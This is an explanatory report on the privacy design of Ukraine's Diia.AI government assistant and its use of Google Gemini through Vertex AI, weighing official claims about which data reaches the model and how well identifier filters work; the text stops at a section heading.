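# Data protection in Ukraine's Diia.AI and its reliance on Google Gemini

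## What is Diia.AI, and how did it come to run on Gemini?

Diia.AI is an artificial intelligence assistant inside Diia, the Ukrainian state's platform for digital documents and public services. People write to it in ordinary language. It answers questions about government services and can carry out a few of them within the chat, such as issuing a residence certificate. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation runs both Diia and the assistant. The assistant uses Gemini, a language model that Google owns and runs on its own computers, so it relies on an American company whenever it uses the model to compose an answer.

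### The platform and its registries

Diia has a web portal and a mobile app. Digital State UA's *Diia Reaches 23 Million Users* lists 33 digital documents and more than 70 services, and 1.2 million people use the platform each day, according to dev.ua's *1.2 million daily users and over 160 digital services*. Diia had 24 million users by August 2026, according to InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026). Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the ministry's AI centre, said the portal had 6 million users a year and the app more than 22 million in the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025). The state set aside 736.5 million hryvnias (roughly 18 million US dollars) for the portal in 2025, Komersant.ua reported.

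Diia is designed around a rule that the ministry calls "data in transit", under which the platform keeps no central copy of official records. Ukraine stores these records in state registries, separate databases of residence, income, vehicles and so on. When someone opens a document in Diia, the platform requests the record from the registry and displays it. In October, *В "Дії" з'явиться нова функція для водіїв* (Чиренко, 2026) described a planned feature for drivers that follows the same pattern. After a road accident, the app is to retrieve details of the driver, the car and the insurance policy from the motor insurers' bureau so that the people involved can fill in an accident report.

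A chat fits this rule less well, because no registry holds it. The portal saves the full text history so that users can return to a conversation, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Just say your request* (2026). Users can delete that history, as Главком's *Кредитну історію тепер можна отримати через Дія.AI* (2026) notes. Until they do, Diia.AI keeps a record of what they asked the state, which does not happen when it only displays a document from a registry.

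### What the assistant consists of

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce fitting replies to text. It composes each answer afresh, so identical questions may get different answers, as Fedorov warns in *Diia.AI*, an opinion piece he wrote as minister when the assistant opened. He also warns that the wording of a request affects the quality of the reply. Because an LLM composes its answers afresh, it can also produce a fluent answer that is wrong. Such an error is more serious when someone asks which benefit to claim than when they ask for a recipe.

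Google does not let customers download Gemini, so Diia.AI uses it remotely through Vertex AI, the Google Cloud platform that gives organisations access to Gemini under business terms. Diia's systems send text over the internet to Google's machines, which run the model on it and send back the result. Some text therefore leaves Diia every time Gemini answers, though the ministry says this text does not include citizens' personal data.

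The ministry says Diia.AI is an "agent", not merely a chatbot. Roman Kyslyi, chief AI officer at the ministry's AI centre, wrote in *Епоха AI-агентів*, a column for РБК-Україна, that older chatbots follow a fixed script, whereas an agent can take in context, make decisions and carry out tasks. An LLM on its own can only produce text, so to carry out a task it needs software that passes a request to another system and returns the result.

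For example, a user can order a credit report in the app by typing one sentence saying they want their credit history, without filling in a form. The assistant checks whether they have already used the one free report the credit bureau gives them each year. It then takes the user's taxpayer number, which Diia has already verified, and sends a request to the bureau. The bureau searches its database, and the user receives the report as a PDF in the chat.

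Other services leave more to the user. For a traffic fine, the assistant posts a notice and a payment link, and the user decides whether to pay. Fedorov describes agents in general as "autonomously executing all stages of task completion". That fits the ministry's goal but overstates the autonomy of an assistant that issues certificates and payment links.

### From announcement to app

Fedorov announced the project in May 2025. In *Diia will have an AI assistant for services* (2025), the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine promised a June beta test on the portal of an assistant that would help people obtain a service or certificate and find the nearest office offering public services in person. The ministry missed that date. In June it launched a different tool, a support consultant based on OpenAI's ChatGPT that answers questions in Telegram, Viber and Facebook Messenger. The figures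 in Babel's *More than half of the requests in "Diia" are already processed* are for this consultant, not Diia.AI.

Diia.AI opened on the portal on 1 September 2025, according to dev.ua's *Over 35,000 Ukrainians have already used "Diia.AI"*. The ministry's team showed it to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy the same day, according to the President of Ukraine's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (2025). The release was an open beta, a test version that anyone could use, and it could complete only one service. A user wrote "I need an income certificate", the document appeared in their portal account, and they received an email saying it was ready. For everything else, the assistant gave advice. For example, someone with a damaged home would learn about the state's eRestoration programme, how to submit photographs and how to apply to the commission.

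Diia.AI was slow to add services. At the launch, Fedorov promised five more in the near future, as *AI assistant launched on Diia portal* reported. A month later, Ovcharenko said the team would start with the ten most popular, because 20 core services account for 70% of all requests in Diia. But in March 2026, *A global case study from Google* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026) still named the income certificate as the service people could order.

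The app version followed on 14 May 2026, again as an open beta. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) lists three services: residence certificates for adults, residence certificates for children, and payment of traffic fines. Dovhaniuk's *"Diia" launched its own AI agent in the application* describes how they work. The assistant generates an adult's certificate, and the user downloads it from the chat. Parents can select one or more children and receive their certificates the same way. For a fine, the chat shows the amount, the date and the details of the violation, and the assistant sends a receipt after payment. Razomua.media's *The State Learned to Listen* also lists the income certificate, but according to the ministry, that service is on the portal.

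Razomua.media also reported a promise of further services within a few weeks. The next additions came more slowly:

- In July 2026 the portal version gained a voice mode, which the ministry developed with ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic speech. By then the portal chat could also find information about a user's sole proprietorship (a one-person business) and check their insurance record.
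- In late September the credit report arrived in the app.
- In October the ministry said that it aimed to bring voice to the app by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026).

The ministry also plans for Diia to suggest programmes that a person has not asked about, based on registry data such as their student status or membership of a group entitled to benefits. InternetUA reported in August that the first such service would start by the end of 2026. 24 Канал's *У «Дії» взимку запустять три нові послуги для українців та іноземців* (2026), published on 1 December, lists the payment of tax debts, transfers from foreign bank cards and access for foreigners as this winter's new services, and presents them as additions to the Diia app and portal in general.

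### Why Gemini, and which Gemini

At the portal launch, Fedorov identified the model as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The ministry and Google publicised their partnership on 9 October 2025 (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development*, 2025). Under the agreement, Gemini is also to power AI tools in Mriia, the state's education app, and on the learning site Diia.Osvita.

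The ministry says it chose Gemini for its speed, its good grasp of Ukrainian and its capacity to handle requests from millions of people, and Vertex AI for its "government-grade" data protection. These reasons are plausible, but none of the ministry's three announcements about the partnership compares Gemini with another model or mentions a tender, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was. The ministry was clearly willing to buy from other companies, since its support consultant ran on ChatGPT. Google gained a showcase and published its own case study of Diia.

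Gemini 2.0 Flash is the last version the ministry is known to have specified, but it may no longer be in use. The ministry referred only to "Gemini Flash" in its March 2026 article and only to "Gemini" in its May announcement of the app.

Fedorov adds that the team "further fine-tuned" the model on Diia and its sister sites for business and education. Strictly, fine-tuning means changing a model by training it on additional examples, but people also use the word loosely for giving a model documents to draw on when it answers, or for adjusting its instructions. Fedorov does not specify which he means. The ministry is similarly unclear when it says the assistant "is still learning". Fedorov does say that users can rate an answer as effective or ineffective through a feedback form and explain why, and that staff use the ratings to improve the assistant.

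### Who built it and who paid

The ministry's main contractor is Kitsoft, a Ukrainian company that builds software for governments. Kitsoft says it built the assistant's technological foundation on Liquio, its low-code platform for assembling software largely from ready-made parts. Andrews (2026), in *Ukraine adds voice AI to public services*, also names Kitsoft as the ministry's development partner for the voice mode. A spoken conversation on the portal therefore relies on at least three companies: Kitsoft for the foundation, Google for the language model and ElevenLabs for the voice.

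Foreign aid supported the work through the UK DIGIT project, which Britain funds and the Eurasia Foundation carries out, and the EGAP programme, which Switzerland backs and the East Europe Foundation carries out. The ministry thanks both for their help with the portal version and the app. It does not say how much either contributed, and the 2025 budget figure covers the whole portal, so the cost of Diia.AI itself is unknown.

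The ministry has had two new heads since the launch. Oleksandr Borniakov, who presented the app version, became acting head in January 2026 after Fedorov left (Захарова, 2026, *Олександр Борняков став тимчасовим очільником Мінцифри*). In July parliament appointed the current minister, Oksana Ferchuk, who came from the Ministry of Defence. Економічна правда asked in *Кінець епохи Мінцифри?* whether the pace of reform would survive without Fedorov. Three weeks into the job, Ferchuk had kept his deputies and the existing strategy, according to her interview with the same newspaper, *Знала Арахамію ще до війни*.

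### How many people use it

Nearly all the published figures come from the ministry. Some cover the portal and others the app, and they count people, messages or documents.

On the portal, 20,000 people sent 64,000 messages in the first two weeks. A quarter of all income certificates issued on the day of release came through the chat, though launch-day curiosity must explain part of that share. An early count in dev.ua gives more than 35,000 users and 1,000 certificates. By March 2026 there were more than 200,000 users and 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). Both counts amount to about three certificates per hundred users. In its first half-year, then, people used Diia.AI mostly to ask questions, and issuing certificates, the service that made it an "agent", was a small part of its use.

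At the summit in May where he announced the app version, Borniakov reported more than 350,000 users and around 2 million messages (Glavnoe.in.ua, 2026). EconoTimes attributes the same numbers to a ministry update in June and says they describe the portal. The June update probably repeated the May count, in which case it doesn't measure use after the app came out.

The app version of the assistant grew much faster, reaching a million users within a week, according to Razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026), and 3 million within a month, according to EconoTimes. The portal's 350,000 can't be added to these totals, because the same person can use both versions. Three million is roughly one in seven of the app's users. Ovcharenko had warned in October 2025 that the load would be "enormous" if a quarter of users turned to the assistant, and it got more than halfway to that share within a month.

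EconoTimes writes that the 3 million used the agent "to generate records and pay fines". The figure counts people, and the article doesn't say how many certificates or payments they completed. It may well include people who opened the chat once out of curiosity. The portal had only three certificates per hundred users, so many app users may not have completed a transaction either, although the app's ratio could be quite different because it offers more services and sends people their fines unasked.

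Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. In October 2025 the ministry said that the assistant could advise on over 200 services, but five months later it said more than 150. dev.ua says the Diia "portal" has 23 million users, while Ovcharenko's figure is 6 million a year, so the two fit only if dev.ua means the whole platform. Ovcharenko also expected the assistant on the portal to receive 300,000 requests a month, twice the original forecast. Use in the first two weeks suggests about half that rate, and the 2 million messages sent over eight and a half months average about 235,000 a month. Either use rose steeply after the first two weeks or he was not counting messages.

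## What reaches Gemini when a citizen makes a request?

According to the ministry, Gemini receives a citizen's request only after Diia has removed whatever identifies the person, and it never receives their records from the state registries. Officials and contractors have given differing accounts of how this works since the launch. Some say Diia deletes personal details before sending the request, while others say it replaces them with codes and restores them when the answer arrives. The ministry doesn't appear to have published a technical specification that would show which account is right.

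### What officials have promised

The first promise covered only official records. In his September 2025 opinion piece, Fedorov wrote that the assistant runs partly on servers inside Diia's secure perimeter, meaning the systems Diia itself controls, and partly in Google's cloud. He wrote that data from state registries "is shielded from the cloud model". The following month, Ukraine's contact point at the OECD added an entry on the assistant to a database of AI policies. That entry, OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025), states that registry data "is not transferred to the cloud".

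Neither statement covers what people type. Diia can keep a registry record out of the cloud by not sending it. Messages are harder to protect because Gemini has to interpret them, and people include names, addresses and taxpayer numbers even when not asked.

On 9 October 2025 the ministry widened the promise from registry data to "user data", which it said "is not fed into the Gemini model". Taken literally, this can't be right, because a request is user data and Gemini has to receive some version of it to reply. Fedorov was more careful three weeks later in Google's *A Vision for AI in Government* (2025), an interview with two of the company's executives, where he said that the mixed infrastructure "ensures citizen data is depersonalized and hidden from the model". The ministry uses "depersonalisation" to mean removing what identifies a person from a text, so on this account Gemini does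 get the text, without the identity. The state-run site Digital State UA then summarised the interview as "No personal data is exposed to the model", which goes further than Fedorov did, since a message with no name in it can still be about someone a reader could identify.

The emphasis changed in February 2026, when the ministry promised in *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026) that Gemini keeps no user data after handling a request and that nobody trains the model on that data. The promise covers text that has already reached Google, so the ministry depends on Google to keep it. A language model doesn't learn from requests while it answers them, so any storage would happen on the servers around it. The promise seems odd after the October statement, because if no user data reached Gemini, there would be nothing to store. The ministry may intend it as a second safeguard in case some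 data gets past the first, but the article doesn't mention a first safeguard.

In March the ministry said that a "gateway" separates the user from the model, that the AI has no access to "raw personal data", and that it answers only from "anonymized information". The word "raw" leaves open whether the AI receives personal data in some processed form, such as a code that stands in for a name.

When the ministry announced the app version on 14 May, it said that personal data "does not enter the public Gemini model". The next day Borniakov, then acting minister, spoke on a panel at a technology event. According to dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*, he said that intermediary software encodes personal data before sending it to the model, then decodes the reply so that the user sees normal information. He said that the model does not receive the data "in plain text" and that the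 ministry could not have launched the product otherwise.

In July, Kyslyi, the ministry's chief AI officer, told Reuters that Ukraine strips personal data from queries because it doesn't "control those models", according to Marchandon and Lo Nostro in *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*. They also report that Diia reaches Gemini through servers within the European Union. Kyslyi's reason implies that he does not think a promise from Google about storage is enough.

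### The path of a request

Kitsoft, the contractor that built much of the system, has given the most detailed public account of how a request moves through it, in an article prepared by the GovTech Alliance of Ukraine. The article mentions awards from November 2025, so it dates from then or later. It mostly describes the portal, and there seems to be no comparable account of the app, so what follows applies to the app only if the two work the same way.

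The user first logs in and consents to the interaction, though Kitsoft doesn't say what the consent covers. Logging in itself does a good deal to protect privacy, because it identifies the user to Diia and so leaves less need to type a name or taxpayer number.

The message also has to pass a guardrail, a filter that blocks requests it classes as harmful or suspicious. Volodymyr Holomb, an engineer at the state enterprise that operates Diia, describes the filter in *Defence-in-Depth*, a summary of a conference talk. He writes that the team built its own after finding that ready-made filters were inadequate and that having an LLM judge every message cost too much. Small, fast classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories) now handle most messages, and an LLM examines only those that need a closer look.

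Holomb's summary does not name that LLM, and Kitsoft's account does not specify whether the guardrail runs before or after identifiers are removed. If the LLM is Gemini and the guardrail runs first, the messages that look most suspicious would go to Google with names still in them. This would not happen if the LLM runs inside the secure perimeter or the guardrail runs after the identifiers are removed.

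Diia then carries out what Kitsoft calls "filtering and complete removal of personal data", including names, addresses and document numbers. Kitsoft says this leaves only the essence of the message, such as "the user wants to open a business". But the user may have written four rambling sentences, and reducing them to those seven words requires an understanding of language, which Gemini is there to provide. Diia may have a smaller model of its own that summarises messages, but it seems more likely that Diia removes the identifiers and sends the rest more or less as the user typed it. In that case, Google's machines receive far more than Kitsoft's example suggests, including whatever people write about their debts, injuries or damaged homes.

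Gemini then identifies which service the user wants. Kitsoft supplies it with descriptions of Diia's services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to tell a model which outside services it can call. Each description lists the details Diia needs and the result the service should return. To call a service, Gemini writes a short piece of text in a fixed format that names the service and fills in the details. Software on Diia's side reads that text and acts on it.

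That software is Liquio, Kitsoft's platform, which the Diia portal already used before the assistant existed. Liquio stores the structure of each service and the order of its steps. Kitsoft added a layer through which the assistant can start a service, connected the services one by one and tested the ways people might use them. The ministry therefore did not have to rebuild its existing systems. This setup also helps with privacy, because Gemini only has to name the service needed and Liquio can look up the person's records without Gemini.

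Diia fetches those records through Trembita, the state's system for exchanging data between registries and public bodies. Vitalii Balashov, the deputy minister responsible for cybersecurity, described the system in a September 2026 column for РБК-Україна about the Diia app in general. Trembita follows the design of Estonia's X-Road, links almost 200 registries and handles more than 32 million exchanges a day. It encrypts each request and signs it with the user's electronic key. Balashov says that even the record of what a user looked for disappears when the session ends, but this can't apply to the chats saved on the portal.

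Gemini writes a general reply, and Diia then adds the personal details on its own servers. Kitsoft says that only the logged-in user sees the finished reply.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a parent called Olena Melnyk writes in the app: "I need a residence certificate for my daughter Sofiia Melnyk, born 4 March 2018. We moved to 12 Sadova Street in Poltava last month." The people, wording and codes are invented because the ministry has not shown what a real request looks like after filtering. The table shows what would happen to Olena's message under both designs that officials and contractors have described.

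| Step | If Diia deletes identifiers | If Diia replaces identifiers with codes |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Diia knows that the user is Olena Melnyk | The same |
| Guardrail (if it comes first) | Checks the full message, names included | The same |
| Text that goes to Gemini | "I need a residence certificate for my daughter. We moved last month." | "I need a residence certificate for my daughter PERSON_1, born DATE_1. We moved to ADDRESS_1 last month." |
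| Gemini's call | Service: child residence certificate. Child: not given | Service: child residence certificate. Child: PERSON_1 |
| Choice of child, inside Diia | Diia lists Olena's children and she ticks Sofiia | Diia looks up PERSON_1 in its key and finds Sofiia |
| Registry | Diia fetches Sofiia's residence record | The same |
| Gemini's reply | "The certificate is ready to download." | "The certificate for PERSON_1 is ready to download." |
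| What Olena sees | "The certificate is ready to download", with the file | "The certificate for Sofiia Melnyk is ready to download", with the file |

Dovhaniuk reported that parents using the real app tick the child or children they want a certificate for. This resembles the middle column and is a sensible design, because Gemini never needs the child's name to complete the service. But it doesn't show which design the ministry uses, since parents can still type the name, and Diia then has to handle it somehow.

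In both columns, Gemini receives the information that someone has a daughter and moved house last month. These details reveal little here, but how much the remaining details reveal depends on the message.

The table also covers only the first message, and longer conversations are harder to filter. An LLM keeps no memory from one request to the next, so chat software normally resends the earlier messages each time the user writes a new one. If Olena then asks "Is that our new address on it?", Gemini can interpret the question only if Diia resends the earlier messages. These include a reply into which Diia may have inserted Sofiia's name, so Diia would have to filter its own replies as well as Olena's messages. Neither Kitsoft nor the ministry has described how Diia handles this.

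### Deletion or codes?

Kitsoft's phrase "complete removal" and the word "strips" in the Reuters report of Kyslyi's remarks both suggest deletion. Borniakov instead described codes, as did Apolitical's case study of Diia.AI, published on a website for public servants. According to the case study, Diia replaces identifying information with "neutral placeholders" before a request reaches the model, and a government system restores the information afterwards. The case study includes a note that its writers used AI, so it is weaker evidence than an official's own words.

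It isn't clear exactly what Borniakov meant. In dev.ua's English version, he says that the software "encrypts" personal data and, two sentences later, that the data is "encoded". The exact verb is weak evidence because the translation is rough (the guardrail comes out as "Hard Rail") and the article gives 350,000 as the number of certificates the assistant had issued, whereas the ministry had given it as the number of users. True encryption would make little difference to Gemini anyway. An encrypted address would serve as a placeholder, a string of meaningless characters that the model could copy into its reply but not interpret.

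Diia can therefore either delete identifiers or pseudonymise them, which means replacing them with codes that can be reversed with a key. Pseudonymisation, unlike deletion, requires Diia to keep a key at least until the answer comes back, and anyone who obtained both the key and Google's copy of the text could restore the names. The protection then depends partly on how well the ministry guards the key and how soon it destroys it. It also depends on whether Diia issues new codes for each conversation. If Sofiia were PERSON_1 in every conversation her mother had with the assistant, anyone with Google's copies could link those conversations.

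Replacing names with codes makes the assistant more useful than deleting them would. When a parent asks about two children, Gemini can distinguish PERSON_1 from PERSON_2. If Diia deleted the names, a sentence comparing the children would no longer make sense.

The two accounts may not conflict. Kitsoft was writing about the portal and Borniakov was speaking the day after the app launch, so the ministry may have changed the design by then. Or Kitsoft may have used "complete removal" loosely, since Google doesn't receive the name either way. Kitsoft built the system and ought to know how it works, but Borniakov was answering this exact question, and he described Diia decoding the reply, which is hard to confuse with deletion. It therefore seems more likely that names are replaced with codes, at least in the app.

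### Which Gemini is "public"?

In its 14 May announcement, the ministry wrote that personal data does not enter the "public" Gemini model. The earlier statements did not include the qualifier "public". *Diia.AI on smartphones*, the version published by the Swiss-backed aid programme EGAP, uses "general" instead. Both presumably translate the same Ukrainian sentence.

If the public model is the Gemini chatbot that anyone can open in a browser, the ministry is promising almost nothing. Diia.AI uses Gemini through Vertex AI instead, so the ministry's statement would be true even if Diia sent every name and address to Vertex AI. If the ministry means any Gemini model that Google runs, it is making the same promise as Kitsoft.

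The rest of the sentence, that personal data stays "exclusively within Diia's secured perimeter", supports the broader meaning. Fedorov had described the perimeter and Google's cloud as separate parts of the system, so data that stays within the perimeter can't be on Vertex AI. Kyslyi's remark in July also concerned the queries that Diia.AI sends. The ministry probably intended the stronger promise, though it could have made that clear by leaving out the adjective.

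### Answers that depend on a person's own records

Gemini doesn't need to read a certificate that a citizen requests, because Diia produces the file and puts it in the chat. But the assistant also answers questions about people's own affairs. According to Kitsoft, it can look up records including tax group, real estate, land, and pension and insurance. UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine* mentioned checks on property and business data at the launch.

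When an LLM calls an outside service, the software around it normally feeds the result back to the model, which uses it to write the answer. In Diia.AI, that would send registry data to Google. To keep its promise, Diia has to withhold the result from Gemini. Kitsoft says it does this by adding the personal data after Gemini has written its reply. For example, if a sole trader asks which tax group they belong to, Gemini can write a sentence with a gap for Diia to fill.

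This works for looking up a fact but not for reasoning about one. Suppose the trader asks whether they now earn too much to stay in their group. Gemini can't answer without knowing their group and income. Replacing the income with a code such as AMOUNT_1 would not help, because the code could stand for any amount. Diia could make the comparison with ordinary software, or Gemini could list the limits for all the groups and let the trader check. Otherwise, Diia would have to send the figures without the name, which would still put registry data in the cloud.

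People outside the ministry could partly test this. A user could ask a question whose answer depends on a figure in their own records, without typing the figure, and see whether the reply reflects it. A tailored answer would not prove that Gemini had received the figure, since Diia might have done the calculation itself, but it would give the ministry something specific to explain. What Gemini receives will matter more if Diia starts suggesting programmes to people based on their registry data, as the ministry plans.

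### Fine-tuning or retrieval?

Google could receive training examples as well as live requests. Fedorov wrote that the team had "further fine-tuned" Gemini. If he was using the term strictly, staff prepared examples, such as questions with good answers, and trained the model on them. That training has to run on Google's machines, so staff would have had to send the examples there.

The ministry's technical staff describe a different method. In *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, a conference talk summary, Ovcharenko says the team used an approach based on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) "to fight misinformation". In *AI as a Product*, Denys Korovin, a product manager at the ministry's AI centre, also promises to explain "how our RAG architecture works" in his own talk.

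RAG supplies the model with relevant text without changing the model itself. If someone asks how to sell a car through Diia, the software searches a store of documents for passages about selling cars. It sends those passages to Gemini along with the question, and Gemini uses them to write an answer. The search often uses a second model to convert the question into a list of numbers that the software can compare with the stored passages. If that model also runs in a cloud, the question is sent there too.

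The evidence for retrieval is better than the evidence for fine-tuning. Ovcharenko and Korovin both worked on the assistant, and neither of their summaries mentions fine-tuning. Fedorov was writing for the general public, and he says the team tuned the model on "internal digital infrastructure", which would be a strange thing to train a language model on. Two OECD entries repeat his claim, but Ukraine's contact point supplied both and they follow his wording closely, so they don't confirm it independently. The team could also have used both methods, as many developers do.

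The privacy risks of retrieval and fine-tuning depend on where the text comes from. Retrieval of the kind Ovcharenko describes adds descriptions of public services, which contain no personal data, to each question. Fine-tuning would send Google a set of examples in advance. This would also be harmless if staff wrote the examples, but if they took them from real conversations, Google would receive citizens' words that the filter on live requests might not have screened. Models can also sometimes reproduce passages from their training text.

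Fedorov's description of user feedback gives this worry some basis. He wrote that the team uses people's ratings and comments to "fine-tune the assistant", and the second OECD entry, from January 2026, contains the same statement. He may have meant only that staff read the complaints and correct the documents or instructions, which would not require the comments to leave Diia. If he meant training, the ministry's promise in February that the model does not use user data "for further training" needs to be qualified. The promise could still be true of Google's own training even if the ministry trained its version of the model on what users had written.

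Retrieval isn't inherently safe, either. *Від ШІ-асистентів до ШІ-агентів* ("From AI assistants to AI agents"), a guide that the ministry published in April 2026, notes that RAG lets a model work with personal or corporate data. Software that searched a registry in the same way would put a citizen's record into Gemini's input. In September 2025, Fedorov in effect promised that Diia does not do this.

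The choice also affects how quickly staff can correct a mistake. If the rules for a benefit change, a retrieval system gives the new answer once someone replaces the document, while a fine-tuned model may keep giving the old one until the team retrains it.

### What the ministry has published about the system

No privacy notice, audit or impact assessment for Diia.AI appears to be public. People can learn from a privacy notice which organisation is responsible for their data, why it needs the data, who else receives it and how to object. An impact assessment is an internal study of the risks to the people whose data is used. The ministry may have done an impact assessment without publishing it, and may think a general notice for Diia covers the chat.

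The ministry's advice sets a higher standard. Its April guide, which covers both public bodies and companies, recommends that anyone launching an AI agent first establish a legal basis for using personal data and prepare a privacy notice. They should also disclose whether the agent relies on external models and whether it passes data to other organisations. The guide calls for assessing the risks to personal data from the planning stage onward, and suggests that developers examine the effects on human rights. It only makes recommendations, and it appeared seven months after the portal version opened and a month before the app version came out.

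The guide rates AI systems for autonomy on a scale from zero to five. It gives Diia.AI as an example of level three, where a system acts within set rules while a person monitors it and can intervene. At that level, the guide says, an operator needs alerts, a record of what the agent has done and a way to stop it. The guide describes its examples as illustrations only, so the listing doesn't show that anyone checked Diia.AI against these requirements.

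The ministry has been open about using an external model, naming Gemini and Vertex AI in press releases and repeating both names since. It has not explained what the filter looks for, how often it fails, how long Diia keeps the key to any codes, or how a citizen could find out what Diia had sent about them.

The ministry has published privacy notices for other services. Its *Privacy Notice* for e-residents names the ministry as the controller, which decides how and why to use the data, and the state enterprise Diia as the processor, which handles the data on the ministry's behalf. It also gives an address for questions. Diia.Education's *Privacy Notice* names the ministry as controller too. A similar notice for Diia.AI would presumably have to specify Google's role.

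The Ukrainian statements don't address whether removing personal data counts as processing it. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, which covers the British government's own chatbot, says that personal data is filtered out of the published pages the chatbot draws on, and that "Filtering or removing is classed as processing." By that standard, Diia processes personal data when it strips a name from Olena's message, even if Google never receives the name. The ministry would still have to explain that processing to her, even if it promised that nothing personal reaches Gemini.

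Independent reviewers have not established what reaches Gemini. The OECD examined Ukraine's use of AI in public services in *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, but its analysis stops at June 2025, before Diia.AI opened. According to Apolitical's case study, the ministry's AI centre said in a European Commission profile that it still needed to improve documentation and governance before others could reuse the system or before it could comply fully with European regulations.

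## How well does removing identifiers protect people?

Neither the ministry nor Kitsoft has published an error rate for the filter meant to keep names and numbers from reaching Gemini. Nearly all the similar filters that researchers have measured miss some identifiers, especially when people write carelessly. Even a filter that caught every identifier would leave in other details people write about their lives, which are sometimes enough to identify them.

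### How software finds personal data

Software finds numbers with a fixed format by matching patterns. A Ukrainian taxpayer number has ten digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the other nine. A program can find every run of ten digits and test the check digit, which usually separates taxpayer numbers from phone numbers. This is fast and rarely flags the wrong thing. But if someone mistypes one digit, the number fails the test and a strict filter lets it through, even though nine correct digits are nearly as revealing as ten.

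Names and places have no fixed format. To find them, developers train a recogniser, usually a small language model, on texts in which people have marked every name. The recogniser then uses the surrounding words to predict whether a new word is a name. This is harder in Ukrainian than in English. Names change their endings with the grammar, so "for Sofiia" is *dlia Sofii*. Many names are also ordinary words, such as Nadiia ("hope") and Melnyk ("miller"). Capital letters usually distinguish the two in print, but people often leave them out in a chat.

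Researchers score these filters on recall, the share of the identifiers in a text that the filter finds, and precision, the share of what it removes that is an identifier. If some messages contain 50 names and a filter removes 60 words, 45 of them names, its recall is 45/50, or 90%, and its precision is 45/60, or 75%. Low recall exposes people, while low precision makes the assistant worse because Gemini gets incomplete messages. A developer can nearly always raise recall by removing more, but this lowers precision.

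Many papers report only F1, which combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An F1 of 0.90 could describe a filter that misses 10% of identifiers, or one that misses 18% but never removes anything by mistake. F1 is therefore only a rough guide to how much leaks.

### How often filters miss something

*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) reports the published test closest to Diia's design as Borniakov described it. The Russian-language test compared tools that replace personal data with placeholders before text goes to an outside model. It used 1,810 synthetic texts of about 90 characters each, roughly the length of a chat message. The best existing tool found 97.7% of identifying numbers and 99.5% of names and addresses. It left a complete identifier visible in 0.7% of the texts, but more than half of the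 texts contained no identifiers.

The same tool did much worse on 1,000 longer synthetic documents, such as contracts and medical summaries. It found 92.4% of the numbers and 73.4% of the names, addresses and organisations, and 61% of the documents still showed at least one whole value. The results were worse partly because each document held about 30 values, which gave the tool more chances to miss one, and partly because the tool doesn't look for organisations. It leaked values in 41% of the clean documents and in 89% of those with typos, odd spacing or unusual number formats.

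Beskorovainyi also built his own filter on top of two of the tools, and it leaked in only 0.3% of the Russian documents. He developed it on documents from the same generator that produced the test documents, and he did not try it on real ones. The result is best read as what a developer can achieve when they know what the text will look like. The ministry has some of that advantage because it knows the format of every Ukrainian document number, but it can't predict how people will write in a chat.

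His test also showed a drawback of using codes. In Russian, the software restored only 94.6% of name placeholders correctly, mostly because it put surnames in the wrong grammatical form, such as "Kharitony" for "Kharitonov". About a quarter of the answers contained at least one such failure. Ukrainian surnames change their endings in a similar way. If Diia restores names from codes, some users have probably seen their own names restored incorrectly. A few screenshots of such errors would be decent evidence that the ministry chose this design.

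Fewer results exist for Ukrainian. In *MultiGraSCCo*, Baroud, Otto and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to translate 63 synthetic German clinical texts into nine languages, then trained models to find personal information in each language. In Ukrainian, two models scored an F1 of 0.90 and 0.92 on direct identifiers, such as names, but 0.72 and 0.77 on indirect ones, such as details about someone's family or appearance.

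Chaplynskyi and Romanyshyn (2024), in *Introducing NER-UK 2.0*, reported a similar figure from a broader test, an F1 of 0.89 for a recogniser of names, places and eleven other categories. They had marked up 560 Ukrainian texts, including news, social media posts and legal documents. Radchenko and Drushchak (2025) matched that score in *Improving Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages Using Large Language Models*.

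If recall in these tests was about as high as F1, the models missed roughly one direct identifier in ten. A filter for Diia should do better, because it can also use patterns to detect numbers and be trained on Diia's own messages. But chat messages are messier than the clinical texts, whose typos GPT-4.1 had corrected before translating them.

The ministry could measure its error rate in removing identifiers fairly easily. It has already supplied citizens' reviews of its digital services for *UAReviews* (Kyslyi, Pysmennyi and Mykhailov, 2026), a public set of 11,580 Ukrainian texts that students labelled by emotion and intent. Labelling names and addresses in a sample of real chats would be similar work, and the ministry could publish the error rate without publishing the chats.

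LLMs are better than older tools at spotting sensitive details. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, ran five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, which include Russian but not Ukrainian. Presidio, a widely used free tool that combines patterns with a recogniser, found 7% of the most sensitive details, such as illnesses, religion and birth dates. GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. (The scoring treats a detail as missed if the detector gives it the wrong label, so these figures somewhat understate how much each would hide.)

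Diia can't sensibly use either of those LLMs as its filter, because both run on outside companies' servers. Diia would have to send the full message to one American company to hide it from another. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model anyone can download and run, found 57%. The ministry may not want to remove illnesses in any case, since Gemini can hardly advise on a disability benefit if the message leaves out the disability.

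### Mixed Ukrainian and Russian

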